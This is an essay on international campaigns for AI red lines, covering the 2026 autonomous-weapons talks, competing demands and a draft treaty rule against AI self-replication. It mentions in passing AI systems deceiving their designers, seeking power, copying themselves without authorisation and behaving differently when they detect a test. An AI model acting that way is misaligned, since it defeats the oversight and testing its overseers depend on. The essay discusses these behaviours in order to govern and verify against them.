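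On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) accuses states including Russia and the United States of weakening widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also covers only international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and leaves out other international law such as human rights. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a similar account from the Washington Post, which had seen documents and spoken to three people familiar with the talks.

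Those deletions matter for AI campaigns because the words that Russia and the United States took out were close to what a red line on the behaviour of AI systems would need. A rule about design applies to a developer before anybody is hurt, while the law of armed conflict mostly applies to a commander in a war.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then formed a core group and proposed twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, as Magnus Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Løvold has given the most detailed public account of these talks, but he is not neutral, since he works for Lex International, an advocacy group founded by ICAN's former director. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable that ended in 2028.

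By 2026 the coalition could also point to a weapon in use, which it couldn't do at the start. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine, and ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes their use as widespread. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), is more cautious. In it, activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few places, but no army has rolled them out widely.

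### What the counts of states measure

Supporters of a treaty quote several totals, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

| States | Date | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | Up to September 2026 | States that have ever expressed general support for a legally binding instrument |
| 76 | 4 September 2026 | States ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, 70 of them CCW members |
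| 163 | 29 October 2026 | Votes in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging negotiations on "an instrument" |
| 98 | Mid-November 2026 | States that the coalition counted as supporting a binding instrument halfway through the Review Conference |

The resolution has the largest number of supporting states but asks for the weakest commitment. It urged the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold quoted it in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). An instrument can be a voluntary code, so a government that opposes a treaty could consistently vote for the resolution. The vote was also preliminary, since it took place in the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament before the full Assembly votes. Russia, the United States, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained.

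The 163 votes in favour do not by themselves show growing support. In 2023 the same committee voted 164 to 5 for the first resolution, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports 161 votes for the second. Small changes may reflect little more than which states were present. In 2024 five more states voted yes when the resolution reached the full Assembly, bringing the total to 166, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The 2025 resolution passed the Assembly by 164 votes to 6.

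The 2025 text only asked states to complete the draft elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A year later, about as many governments voted for the stronger step of going ahead with negotiations.

The figure of 98 comes from the Stop Killer Robots coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. It counts states' positions rather than votes, but it is the best of the four numbers for judging how much support a treaty had at the conference. If all 98 states belong to the CCW, they make up about three quarters of its 128 members. That would have been enough under the two-thirds rule in Oslo in 1997, but under the CCW's consensus rule they could not decide anything on their own.

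The numbers also don't show which countries speak most. Russia spoke more than any other country at the expert group's March 2026 session. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often there, Automated Decision Research classes 13 as supporters of a binding instrument, eight as non-supporters and five as undeclared.

### The night of 20 to 21 November

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately objected to the European Union's speaking rights and blocked the agenda. CCW meetings had stalled this way before. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) describes states refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, and suggests that this was why hardly anyone wanted to chair the 2026 conference. Delegates worked informally all week and never adopted an agenda, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official interviewed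 in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

A clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening delegates had put square brackets around all its operative parts to mark the wording as disputed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the stages that followed.

| Time | What states would do | What would result |
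|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain |
| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

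Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said only that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The evidence that the United States applied pressure that night is more indirect. It had voted against the October resolution, helped to weaken the September text and preferred voluntary guidelines. Løvold says it gradually weakened the mandate earlier in the week, but that the last objections came from Russia.

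A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a binding treaty, as it did after 2019, when the General Assembly set up a committee, on a proposal from Russia, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. The other changes were worse for the majority. The mandate no longer names a protocol or any prohibition, and each member can block the result in 2028. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty. The coalition called it a "watered-down mandate". In October it had said that states should reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol, but its allies accepted this one.

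### The other large powers

Russia's arguments have not been very consistent. In 2023 Russia opposed the General Assembly resolution, arguing that it would undermine the work of the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Three years later it blocked the agenda of the CCW's own conference. The United States voted for the first resolution in 2023 and against the one in 2026.

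Britain, France, Germany and China did not vote against the October resolution, but they want different things. Britain has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and has preferred non-binding guidance. In 2022, France, Germany and five other European states proposed banning weapons that operate wholly outside human control and regulating the rest. The structure of their proposal is similar to the coalition's, but the ban is much narrower.

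China abstained in 2023. Since 2018 it has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them as systems that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start and that can learn to exceed what humans expect of them. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely constrain China. AI campaigners should likewise expect governments that endorse a red line on frontier models to define it so that it covers no existing system.

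### Whether to leave the forum

Stop Killer Robots and its allies have followed nearly every step of the method except taking negotiations outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments allied with the landmine campaign did so five months after the CCW failed to deliver the ban they wanted, and Norway did so for cluster munitions on the same day that CCW talks failed. Governments have now discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW for more than twelve years. One reason to stay is that the countries most advanced in these weapons take part in the CCW, and a treaty without them would leave most of the weapons unregulated.

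Løvold argues that states serious about the issue must now go elsewhere. By 24 November, none had announced it would. Rauf told Deen that committed states were increasingly prepared to move, but that a process like the one on cluster munitions would depend on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028 and on the majority's political will. The new mandate makes leaving harder, since a hesitant government can now say it wants to see the result first.

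A campaign on frontier AI could avoid some of this by agreeing early with its closest government allies on what result would make them leave a consensus forum, and by what date. Axworthy's invitation worked partly because it gave governments a deadline and an alternative forum.

### Would the method work on frontier AI?

Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions could point to visible victims, but those who want red lines on loss of control of AI have none to point to so far. States can still agree to a ban without them. A 1995 CCW protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them on a battlefield, though everybody can imagine being blinded, and armies lost little by agreeing. The killer-robot campaign suggests that waiting for victims can make a ban harder to win. It began without them, and by the time it could point to a war, several armies depended on the technology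 and were less willing to give it up.

Landmines are distinct physical objects, but even weapons of that kind take work to define in a treaty. The cluster munitions convention, for example, exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can find a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Governments took twelve years to agree on a text defining autonomous weapons. A frontier AI model is even harder to define, because the same model can write a school lesson or a computer virus, and its developer can change its behaviour after release. A campaign would have to define something narrower, such as a model that copies itself onto other computers without permission.

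Frontier AI as a whole most resembles nuclear weapons in its military value. Governments and companies expect enormous advantages from it, and retired generals are not going to tell a president that the country can do without it. Individual red lines are different. No army wants a system that it cannot shut down. Under a rule against such systems, a developer would have to spend time and money on tests and might lose its lead to a rival that skipped them. That is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the technology, so this red line suits the method better than a ban on superintelligence does.

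The landmine ban needed only fairly light verification. Members report each year on what they hold and destroy, and NGOs publish their own annual check. This is enough because a state that hides a few thousand mines does limited damage. With loss of control of AI, a single undeclared system could be enough to cause the harm a treaty was meant to prevent. Inspectors could probably find the very large data centres used to train frontier models, since these need a great deal of electricity and many specialised chips. But they would need access to the model itself to learn how it behaves, and a company can copy a model to another site far more easily than an army can move a stockpile.

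More than fifty countries once produced landmines, while a handful of companies in two countries produce nearly all frontier models. With so few producers, inspection would be much easier, provided both governments agreed to it. If they refused, an AI treaty would have the same problem as the nuclear ban, whose many members had no nuclear weapons to give up.

The most practical argument that a treaty could have an effect without the United States and China concerns supplies. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids members to assist anyone in prohibited activity, and a similar clause in an AI treaty could stop members from supplying developers who crossed a red line. That would hinder American and Chinese developers, who depend on foreign equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced processors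 and memory. However, ASML's machines contain American parts, and countries that rely on the United States for their defence are unlikely to defy it over a treaty it had rejected.

Supporters of the method answer more broadly that stigma also influences states that never sign. The United States joined neither of the conventional weapons treaties but has hardly used landmines since 1991. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, after banks and pension funds in several countries refused to invest in producers. AI companies may be more vulnerable to stigma than arms manufacturers because they sell to the public in almost every country and compete for a small number of researchers who can choose where to work.

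The evidence for this is mixed, because some of the restraint came before the treaty. Congress stopped American exports of landmines in 1992, five years before the ban. Stigma also gave way fairly easily when a major war came. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved landmines for it in 2024. Stigma seems to be a modest deterrent, enough to end a weapon's use when an army barely needs it. With frontier AI, it might shame a company out of releasing a product that deceives its users. It would have much less effect on a government that believed its rival was about to build something decisive, and campaigners could not stigmatise a project they did not know about.

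## Writing the demand

The landmine campaign could state its demand in one sentence because everybody knew what a landmine was and the campaign wanted to get rid of all of them. Organisers of an AI campaign have more to decide. They must choose whether to specify what they want banned or leave that to governments, whether to restrict the people who use AI or the companies that build it, whether to ask for a treaty or something looser, whether to set a deadline, and whether to mention human extinction. Most of these choices affect both who will sign and what a government would have to do to comply.

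### The text of the Global Call

The letter that people sign, as published on *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, is 184 words long. It opens with a list of dangers that includes engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and violations of human rights. The second paragraph warns that some AI systems have already behaved deceptively, that people are giving them more autonomy anyway, and that many experts expect human control to become harder to maintain.

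According to the third paragraph, the red lines should be "clear and verifiable", build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and make "all advanced AI providers" accountable to "shared thresholds". This wording fits some of the campaign's own examples badly, because a general who lets a machine decide on a nuclear launch is not an AI provider, and neither is a police force that monitors a city with someone else's software. "Thresholds" is also a risk-management term, and it recalls the conditional promises companies made in Seoul.

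The demand, in the last paragraph, is for an international agreement by the end of 2026, with red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Taken literally, that means inspectors and penalties within fifteen months. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force more than four years after it was signed, and the organisers' own timetable for 2026 ended with an invitation to negotiate. They probably wanted to stop governments from treating a statement of good intentions as enough. The drawback is that, judged by its text, the campaign missed its target by a wide margin.

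Supporters and reporters have read "international agreement" in different ways. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian NGO that signed, described it as a binding agreement, while Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* referred to "international action". The letter seems to have said "international agreement" since its launch. The launch-day press release from Global Call for AI Red Lines has that wording, Media Rights Agenda quoted the letter's last sentence in the same form, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website still had it in 2026. The explainer on the OECD's site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, instead has "international political agreement", probably taken from a draft or somebody's summary. Without the word "political", people who want a treaty and people who want a declaration can both sign.

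### Whether to name the lines

The letter does not specify any red lines. The website's FAQ gives ten examples, but says that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leaves their definition to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

This makes it much easier to collect signatures. Someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons can sign alongside someone who thinks an army needs them, as long as both can think of something AI should never do. The organisers can also change the examples without asking anyone to sign again, and they seem to have done so. In an interview after the launch, CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO went through eight examples, which did not include children's safety or mass persuasion. Both were on the website by July 2026.

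A government that supports "red lines" commits to nothing until someone specifies what they are. After the UN Security Council debated AI in September 2025, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's director and one of the Call's lead organisers, wrote that almost all Council members favoured "AI regulation or setting red lines". These are very different positions, because a country can favour regulation without wanting to prohibit anything. Even the heads of AI companies ask for regulation. At the same meeting, Secretary-General Guterres asked for a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, which is specific enough for a government to accept or refuse.

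The organisers reply that definitions should be left to scientists and diplomats. This is reasonable, because governments dislike signing a text that somebody else has finished, and a badly drafted technical rule could ban harmless software or fail to cover dangerous software. When critics complained online, Segerie invited them to send specific proposals.

But a campaign can name a line without defining it. The landmine campaign left the legal definition of a mine to negotiators, and its aim was still clear. The Global Call could likewise have named two or three lines and left the details to experts. It would have lost some signatories, though probably not many if it had chosen nuclear launch decisions and AI-generated child abuse images. In return, it could have told which governments agreed.

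The Nobel laureates who met in Rome in July 2026 asked for a specific limit, a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations, as reported by Clarke (2026) in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The word "reckless" weakens this demand considerably, because every nuclear-armed government will say that its own integration is careful.

### Scientists, rights groups and a moratorium

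The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are Track II talks, which are unofficial discussions between experts from rival countries who can report to their governments. Scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone to build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth red line is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would do any of these things. This supports the other four, because tests are unreliable if a system can hide what it would do.

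IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* also proposes enforcing its red lines by making a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its AI rules. The scientists' later statements name fewer prohibitions. In Venice in September 2024, they asked developers to demonstrate the safety of models above certain thresholds, and states to prepare together for emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked states to draw red lines that account for what a system can do and what it tends to do.

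*Drawing the Line* (2026), by Global Partners Digital, an NGO that works on human rights and technology, calls for bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate people or exploit their weaknesses. The NGO argues that this creates no new obligations, since human rights law already restricts practices that a government cannot show to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. That argument may reassure diplomats, but it understates the demand. A ban would take away a government's ability to argue, as it can under a proportionality test, that its cameras are justified in a particular city.

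The broadest demand came on 29 September 2026, when civil society groups called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the approximate number of signatories, and Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) includes the text. Media Rights Agenda describes it as a joint statement by members of the free-expression network IFEX and others, and does not name a lead organiser. Media Rights Agenda had signed the Global Call a year earlier and apparently saw no conflict between the two appeals.

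The moratorium statement defines frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm to humans". Taken literally, that could cover the software in a driverless car, and a regulator would have nothing to measure. The signatories want governments to halt development, financing and sale, companies to stop work immediately, and investors to stop funding it. Only the demand on companies includes deployment, so it is unclear whether governments would have to switch off models already in use.

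The moratorium would last until five conditions hold:

- independent certification of models before release
- disclosure of safety spending, incidents and failed tests
- human rights and environmental duties, with criminal liability for executives
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control
- strict controls in sectors such as health and finance

The signatories work on subjects from labour rights to environmental justice, and the list seems to include something for each of them. As a result, even a perfectly controllable model would be delayed until environmental rules were in place.

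| Text | Prohibitions it names | Form it asks for | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Self-replication and self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, deception about any of these | National rules aligned worldwide, with market access as the incentive | No date |
| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | None | Proof of safety above set thresholds, and joint emergency plans | No date |
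| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | None, but asks states to draw lines on behaviour | International red lines and a coordinating body | No date |
| Global Call, September 2025 | None in the letter, ten examples on the website | An international agreement | End of 2026 |
| Global Partners Digital, July 2026 | Biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, manipulative or exploitative systems | Enforcement of existing human rights law | No date |
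| Moratorium call, September 2026 | All frontier AI for now, and uncontrollable capabilities even afterwards | A moratorium at once and a binding agreement | Until five conditions hold |

Only the Global Call sets a date. A date gives journalists a story and officials a reason to act now. The organisers justified theirs partly with forecasts that AI could become able to spread itself across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. But a date can pass without action, and the Global Call, unlike Axworthy's invitation to Ottawa, had no host.

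Demands based on conditions do not expire in the same way. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and the public approves, according to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*. Somebody would have to decide when these conditions are met. Governments have so far preferred milder wording. Stanciuc reported that the leaders' text of September 2026 goes no further than mandatory testing and a possible oversight body.

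Campaigners for limits on AI rarely coordinate their demands, whereas more than a thousand organisations asked for the same landmine ban. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four other letters from the second half of 2026, whose organisers ranged from think tanks to groups that test AI systems. All four letters treat independent oversight as essential, but the organisers worked separately and set different priorities, and the letters shared few signatories. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, which helped lead the work behind one of the letters, so the comparison is also an appeal for partners. Even so, the lack of coordination is a real problem for a ministry official who receives several demands in one autumn.

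### Restricting users or developers

Six of the Global Call's ten examples concern uses of AI, and four concern the behaviour of AI systems. A red line on use fits existing law fairly well, since police and courts know how to deal with people who make illegal images. But it restrains only the people who give a system orders, so it can do little about a system that acts without orders.

A red line on a model's behaviour applies before the model is released. *AI governance through global red lines* compares it with the rules for nuclear power stations, where the operator must prove that the probability of failure is extremely low before starting the reactor, even if nobody yet knows how to build one that safe. The paper argues that developers of language models probably cannot offer such proof, because they cannot fully trace why a model produces a given output, and if they could, the analysis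 would probably show that the model does cross the line, since it learned by imitating human behaviour. Users also keep searching for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. A government that enforced this standard would have to keep today's most capable models off the market until someone found a better way to build them. Signatories may not realise that a campaign for lines on behaviour, with the burden of proof on the developer, is asking for something close to a moratorium.

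Several lines that the website lists under behaviour are about ability. For example, the line on self-replication would prohibit systems "capable of" it. Ability is easier to test than conduct, because an examiner can tell the model to try. But ability can still be hard to define. The World Economic Forum (2025) points out that whether advice on weapons of mass destruction is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows. A paragraph that is useless to a schoolchild might give a chemist the one step they lack.

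A precise definition can also cover too much. The explainer on the OECD's site suggests defining "power-seeking" as any action that gives an AI system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". An assistant that installs a useful program might well break a rule based on that definition.

### Extinction or present harms

The Global Call's letter does not mention extinction. This disappointed one reader of the organisers' launch post, *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, and another wondered whether extinction was too vague an idea for such a letter. Leaving it out looks sensible if talk of grave threats did hurt the killer-robot campaign.

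The organisers listed both pandemics and unemployment, which gave two signatories, the biochemist Jennifer Doudna and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, a risk each would recognise from their own field. But none of the ten example red lines would stop an employer from replacing clerks with software, and it is difficult to think of one that would. A minister who reads the letter out of concern about jobs will therefore find nothing in the campaign to adopt.

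In other texts, the harms described match the proposed lines more closely. The scientists in Beijing began with catastrophic and existential risks, and all five of their prohibitions follow from those risks. Global Partners Digital describes deepfakes and manipulation as "a present reality" and proposes lines against the systems that cause such harm. A good rule for a drafter is to mention only dangers that the demand would reduce.

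### What the workshops agreed on

Since the launch, the organisers have begun to discuss specific lines with experts. They report on *Global Call for AI Red Lines* that the same six subjects "surfaced independently" in every workshop:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

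"Independently" is too strong, because these were the campaign's own events and its website already gave examples on several of the subjects. The agreement is also only on headings, such as children's safety, that hardly anyone will object to.

The Athens Roundtable shows more clearly where agreement stops. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes the Roundtable's closed session on red lines, which brought together 76 experts from 16 countries on 4 December 2025. They combined manipulation with children's safety and added two more subjects: control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. Among other things, they discussed banning models that update themselves in real time, denying advanced models direct access to the computers they run on, and forbidding AI to decide criminal sentences. The participants did not reach full consensus on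 any of these red lines.

Much of the discussion was about what would go wrong. An inspector cannot easily tell whether a soldier has thought about a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. People react to manipulation differently and often much later, so it is hard to prove that a system caused the harm. Several participants feared that requiring quantifiable evidence would mean nobody ever acted. They also expected governments and companies to claim exemptions for national security.

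The participants broadly agreed that nobody should wait for an ambitious treaty. They preferred conditions in public procurement and financing, rules for particular sectors, and model laws that countries could adapt. On weapons of mass destruction, several wanted courts to apply the existing conventions to AI, because a new treaty might be weaker. Ten weeks earlier, the Global Call had asked for an international agreement within fifteen months. A campaign can reasonably ask for more than it expects to get, but its organisers then need to know privately which smaller results they would accept.

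### Drafting a line on self-replication

The participants in London also warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical means of verification. The website's red line on self-replication would prohibit AI systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". It is a good test case for verification because copying is an identifiable act.

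Improvement probably needs a line of its own. Developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, and the London participants thought that any limit on this would look arbitrary. For copying alone, a negotiator might start from something like this:

| Element | First draft |
|---|---|
| Definition | A system replicates itself if it starts a working copy of its model, or of one with similar abilities, without authorisation. Only the operator can authorise copies, in advance, up to a stated number, and on computers that the operator has a right to use. |
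| Test | Examiners run the model in a sealed imitation of a computer network, during training and before release. Some tasks give it a chance to copy itself, or a reason to, without telling it to do so. |
| Threshold | A model fails if it makes one confirmed attempt. It passes after a fixed number of runs without any. |
| Verifier | A national institute with full access to the model runs the tests, and an international body audits the institute. |
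| Consequence | The developer may not release a failed model or use it internally. If copies escape, the developer must help to shut them down and warn other governments within a day. States that refuse audits lose access to members' markets. |

The definition has to specify whose authorisation counts. A criminal who downloads a model and tells it to spread across other people's computers has given it "explicit human authorization" as the website uses the phrase. The draft rules this out by limiting copies to computers that the operator has a right to use. It also allows approval in advance, since online services routinely start extra copies of a model when demand rises.

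The test would be the most disputed part of the demand. The website's wording prohibits the ability to replicate, which would rule out many useful coding systems, because moving files to another machine and starting a program there is ordinary work for a system administrator. Governments would then ask for exceptions where safeguards are good, and the red line would become a managed risk. Under the draft, examiners would therefore test whether a model tries to copy itself when nobody has asked it to. This approach also has a serious weakness, because some models behave differently when they detect a test. Examiners would need to study the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and they could still miss something.

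If a model attempts to copy itself in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no attempt in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls below 5 per cent once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. So after a thousand runs without an attempt, examiners can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. A model given a million similar tasks a day could still make up to 3,000 attempts daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, examiners would need about three million runs without an attempt. Few everyday tasks would be as likely as the test to prompt an attempt, but somebody would still have to choose an acceptable rate, and any rate above zero will look odd in a text that is supposed to prohibit the behaviour in all circumstances.

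The organisers suggest that an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency act as the verifier, possibly with help from the existing network of national AI safety institutes. Participants at the Athens Roundtable also discussed government-licensed private certifiers, according to The Future Society. A certifier that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient, and a national institute may want to protect its country's companies, so the draft adds an international audit. Neither could test a model it did not know existed. The participants recommended that companies renting out computing power keep logs and that disclosure of large AI workloads be mandatory, so that regulators could see where somebody was training a powerful system.

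The penalty on states is based on the idea of market access from IDAIS. It would hurt a developer that wanted customers in the member states, but only the developer's own government could stop it from training and using a failed model at home.

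## Recruiting Nobel laureates and former leaders

Because the Global Call's letter names no red lines, its organisers could recruit signatories as different as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the actor Stephen Fry. They gave the most prominence to Nobel laureates and former heads of state. Hardly any of these people can decide AI policy, so a campaign needs to know what it wants from them.

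### What a famous name can do

The most obvious benefit is press coverage. Editors would probably have ignored a letter from three research organisations, but a letter from Nobel laureates was newsworthy, and the organisers mentioned the laureates in the headline of their launch release.

A famous supporter can also get a meeting with a serving minister. About twenty laureates met in Chicago in July 2025 for the Nobel Laureate Assembly, a meeting on nuclear war. They planned to share their recommendations directly with leaders, according to the assembly's FAQ.

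Officials who already want to act need political cover. Someone in a foreign ministry who proposes a ban on self-replicating AI may look foolish, but less so if a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate has also asked for red lines. Cover works best when it comes from both political sides. In January 2007, two Republicans and two Democrats, including Henry Kissinger, argued in the Wall Street Journal for a world without nuclear weapons. When President Obama adopted that goal two years later, he could point out that Kissinger shared it. But cover does not make a reluctant leader act. Retired American commanders gave President Clinton such cover to ban landmines, but he still did not join the treaty.

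The Global Call is a weaker signal that concern about AI is not partisan. Many of the politicians profiled on its website are from the centre-left or the Greens, and none is an American Republican. Stiglitz, the first laureate on the list, chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers. Organisers in Chicago wanted a grander role for laureates, whom the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* describes as "a stand-in for the world's collective conscience". Nobody chose them for that role, so a hostile diplomat can make the same complaint about them that Kenneth Anderson made about the landmine NGOs.

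### Three kinds of authority

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are experts on AI itself. They helped invent the methods behind today's models, and Bengio chairs an international scientific report on AI safety. When they warn that people may lose control of AI, a minister cannot easily reply that they don't understand the technology. Hinton also left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, so nobody can accuse him of promoting an employer. Neither has special knowledge of diplomatic questions, such as whether China would accept inspectors.

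Ahmet Üzümcü, an expert on treaties, ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from 2010 to 2018, when it oversaw the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons. Its investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had kept using such weapons. Üzümcü can therefore tell governments from experience what inspectors achieve and what a state can hide from them. Some of that experience won't apply to AI. The *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, held by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists who work on arms control, concluded that traditional arms control models cannot transfer directly to AI because it is a general-purpose technology, not a single weapon.

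Mary Robinson was Ireland's first woman president and then the UN's human rights chief. Juan Manuel Santos won the 2016 Nobel Peace Prize for negotiating an end to Colombia's long war with the FARC guerrillas. Their records give them moral authority on what a society should refuse to do to people, but no special expertise on technical questions such as whether a model can copy itself.

Campaigns tend to count prizewinners generously. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website advertises 15 recipients of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It profiles 15 people with one of these prizes beside their names, but only 12 of them won one themselves. The other three are included because an organisation won the Peace Prize: Üzümcü for the OPCW, and the climate scientists Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which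 has asked people not to call its scientists Nobel laureates.

### The Elders

Santos chairs The Elders, and Robinson chaired it before him. Nelson Mandela founded the group in 2007 to bring together leaders who no longer hold public office. Its members issue public statements and meet serving leaders in private, which few NGOs could do.

The Elders took up AI in May 2023, when they called for a country to ask, through the UN General Assembly, that the International Law Commission draft a treaty creating an international AI safety agency. In February 2024 they joined the Future of Life Institute in an open letter that listed AI with climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons as threats needing long-term leadership. In July 2026 Santos and another member, the Congolese surgeon and Peace Prize laureate Denis Mukwege, signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, which The Elders published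 as *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026).

The group's chair signed the Global Call, but the group is not among the organisations it lists. A campaign that recruits one member should not assume that it has also recruited the other members, or the group's staff and contacts.

### The scientists of 1955

Campaigns of this sort usually treat the Russell–Einstein Manifesto as a precedent. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote most of it after the first hydrogen bomb tests, and Albert Einstein signed it a week before his death. Russell presented it in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories, nine of whom already had a Nobel Prize, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and asked governments to settle disputes peacefully. Russell took care to include people with opposing politics, among them the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist.

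Six days later, eighteen laureates issued a similar warning from Mainau, an island in Lake Constance, but it had much less lasting effect. Russell's text also called on scientists to meet, and an industrialist, Cyrus Eaton, offered to pay. In July 1957, twenty-two scientists, including Americans and Soviets, gathered at Eaton's house in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the meetings that followed took the village's name. Historians still argue about how much the meetings influenced later treaties, but they gave the work a permanent organisation, which still exists although every signatory of Russell's text has died.

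### The assembly at the Vatican and in Rome

Pugwash was also an organising partner of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). The Chicago group and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which won the Peace Prize in 1985, initiated the assembly. More than 200 people met for two days in July 2026 at the papal estate of Castel Gandolfo and on the third day presented the Rome Declaration at Rome's city hall. According to *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) on IPPNW's Peace and Health Blog, the Vatican hosted the assembly because of the Church's opposition to nuclear weapons and Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI.

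Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations among the participants, as well as 20 AI leaders, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Fewer laureates signed, over a dozen according to Diaz-Maurin. Dumont (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, names Maria Ressa, former Italian prime minister Romano Prodi and Agnès Callamard, who heads Amnesty International.

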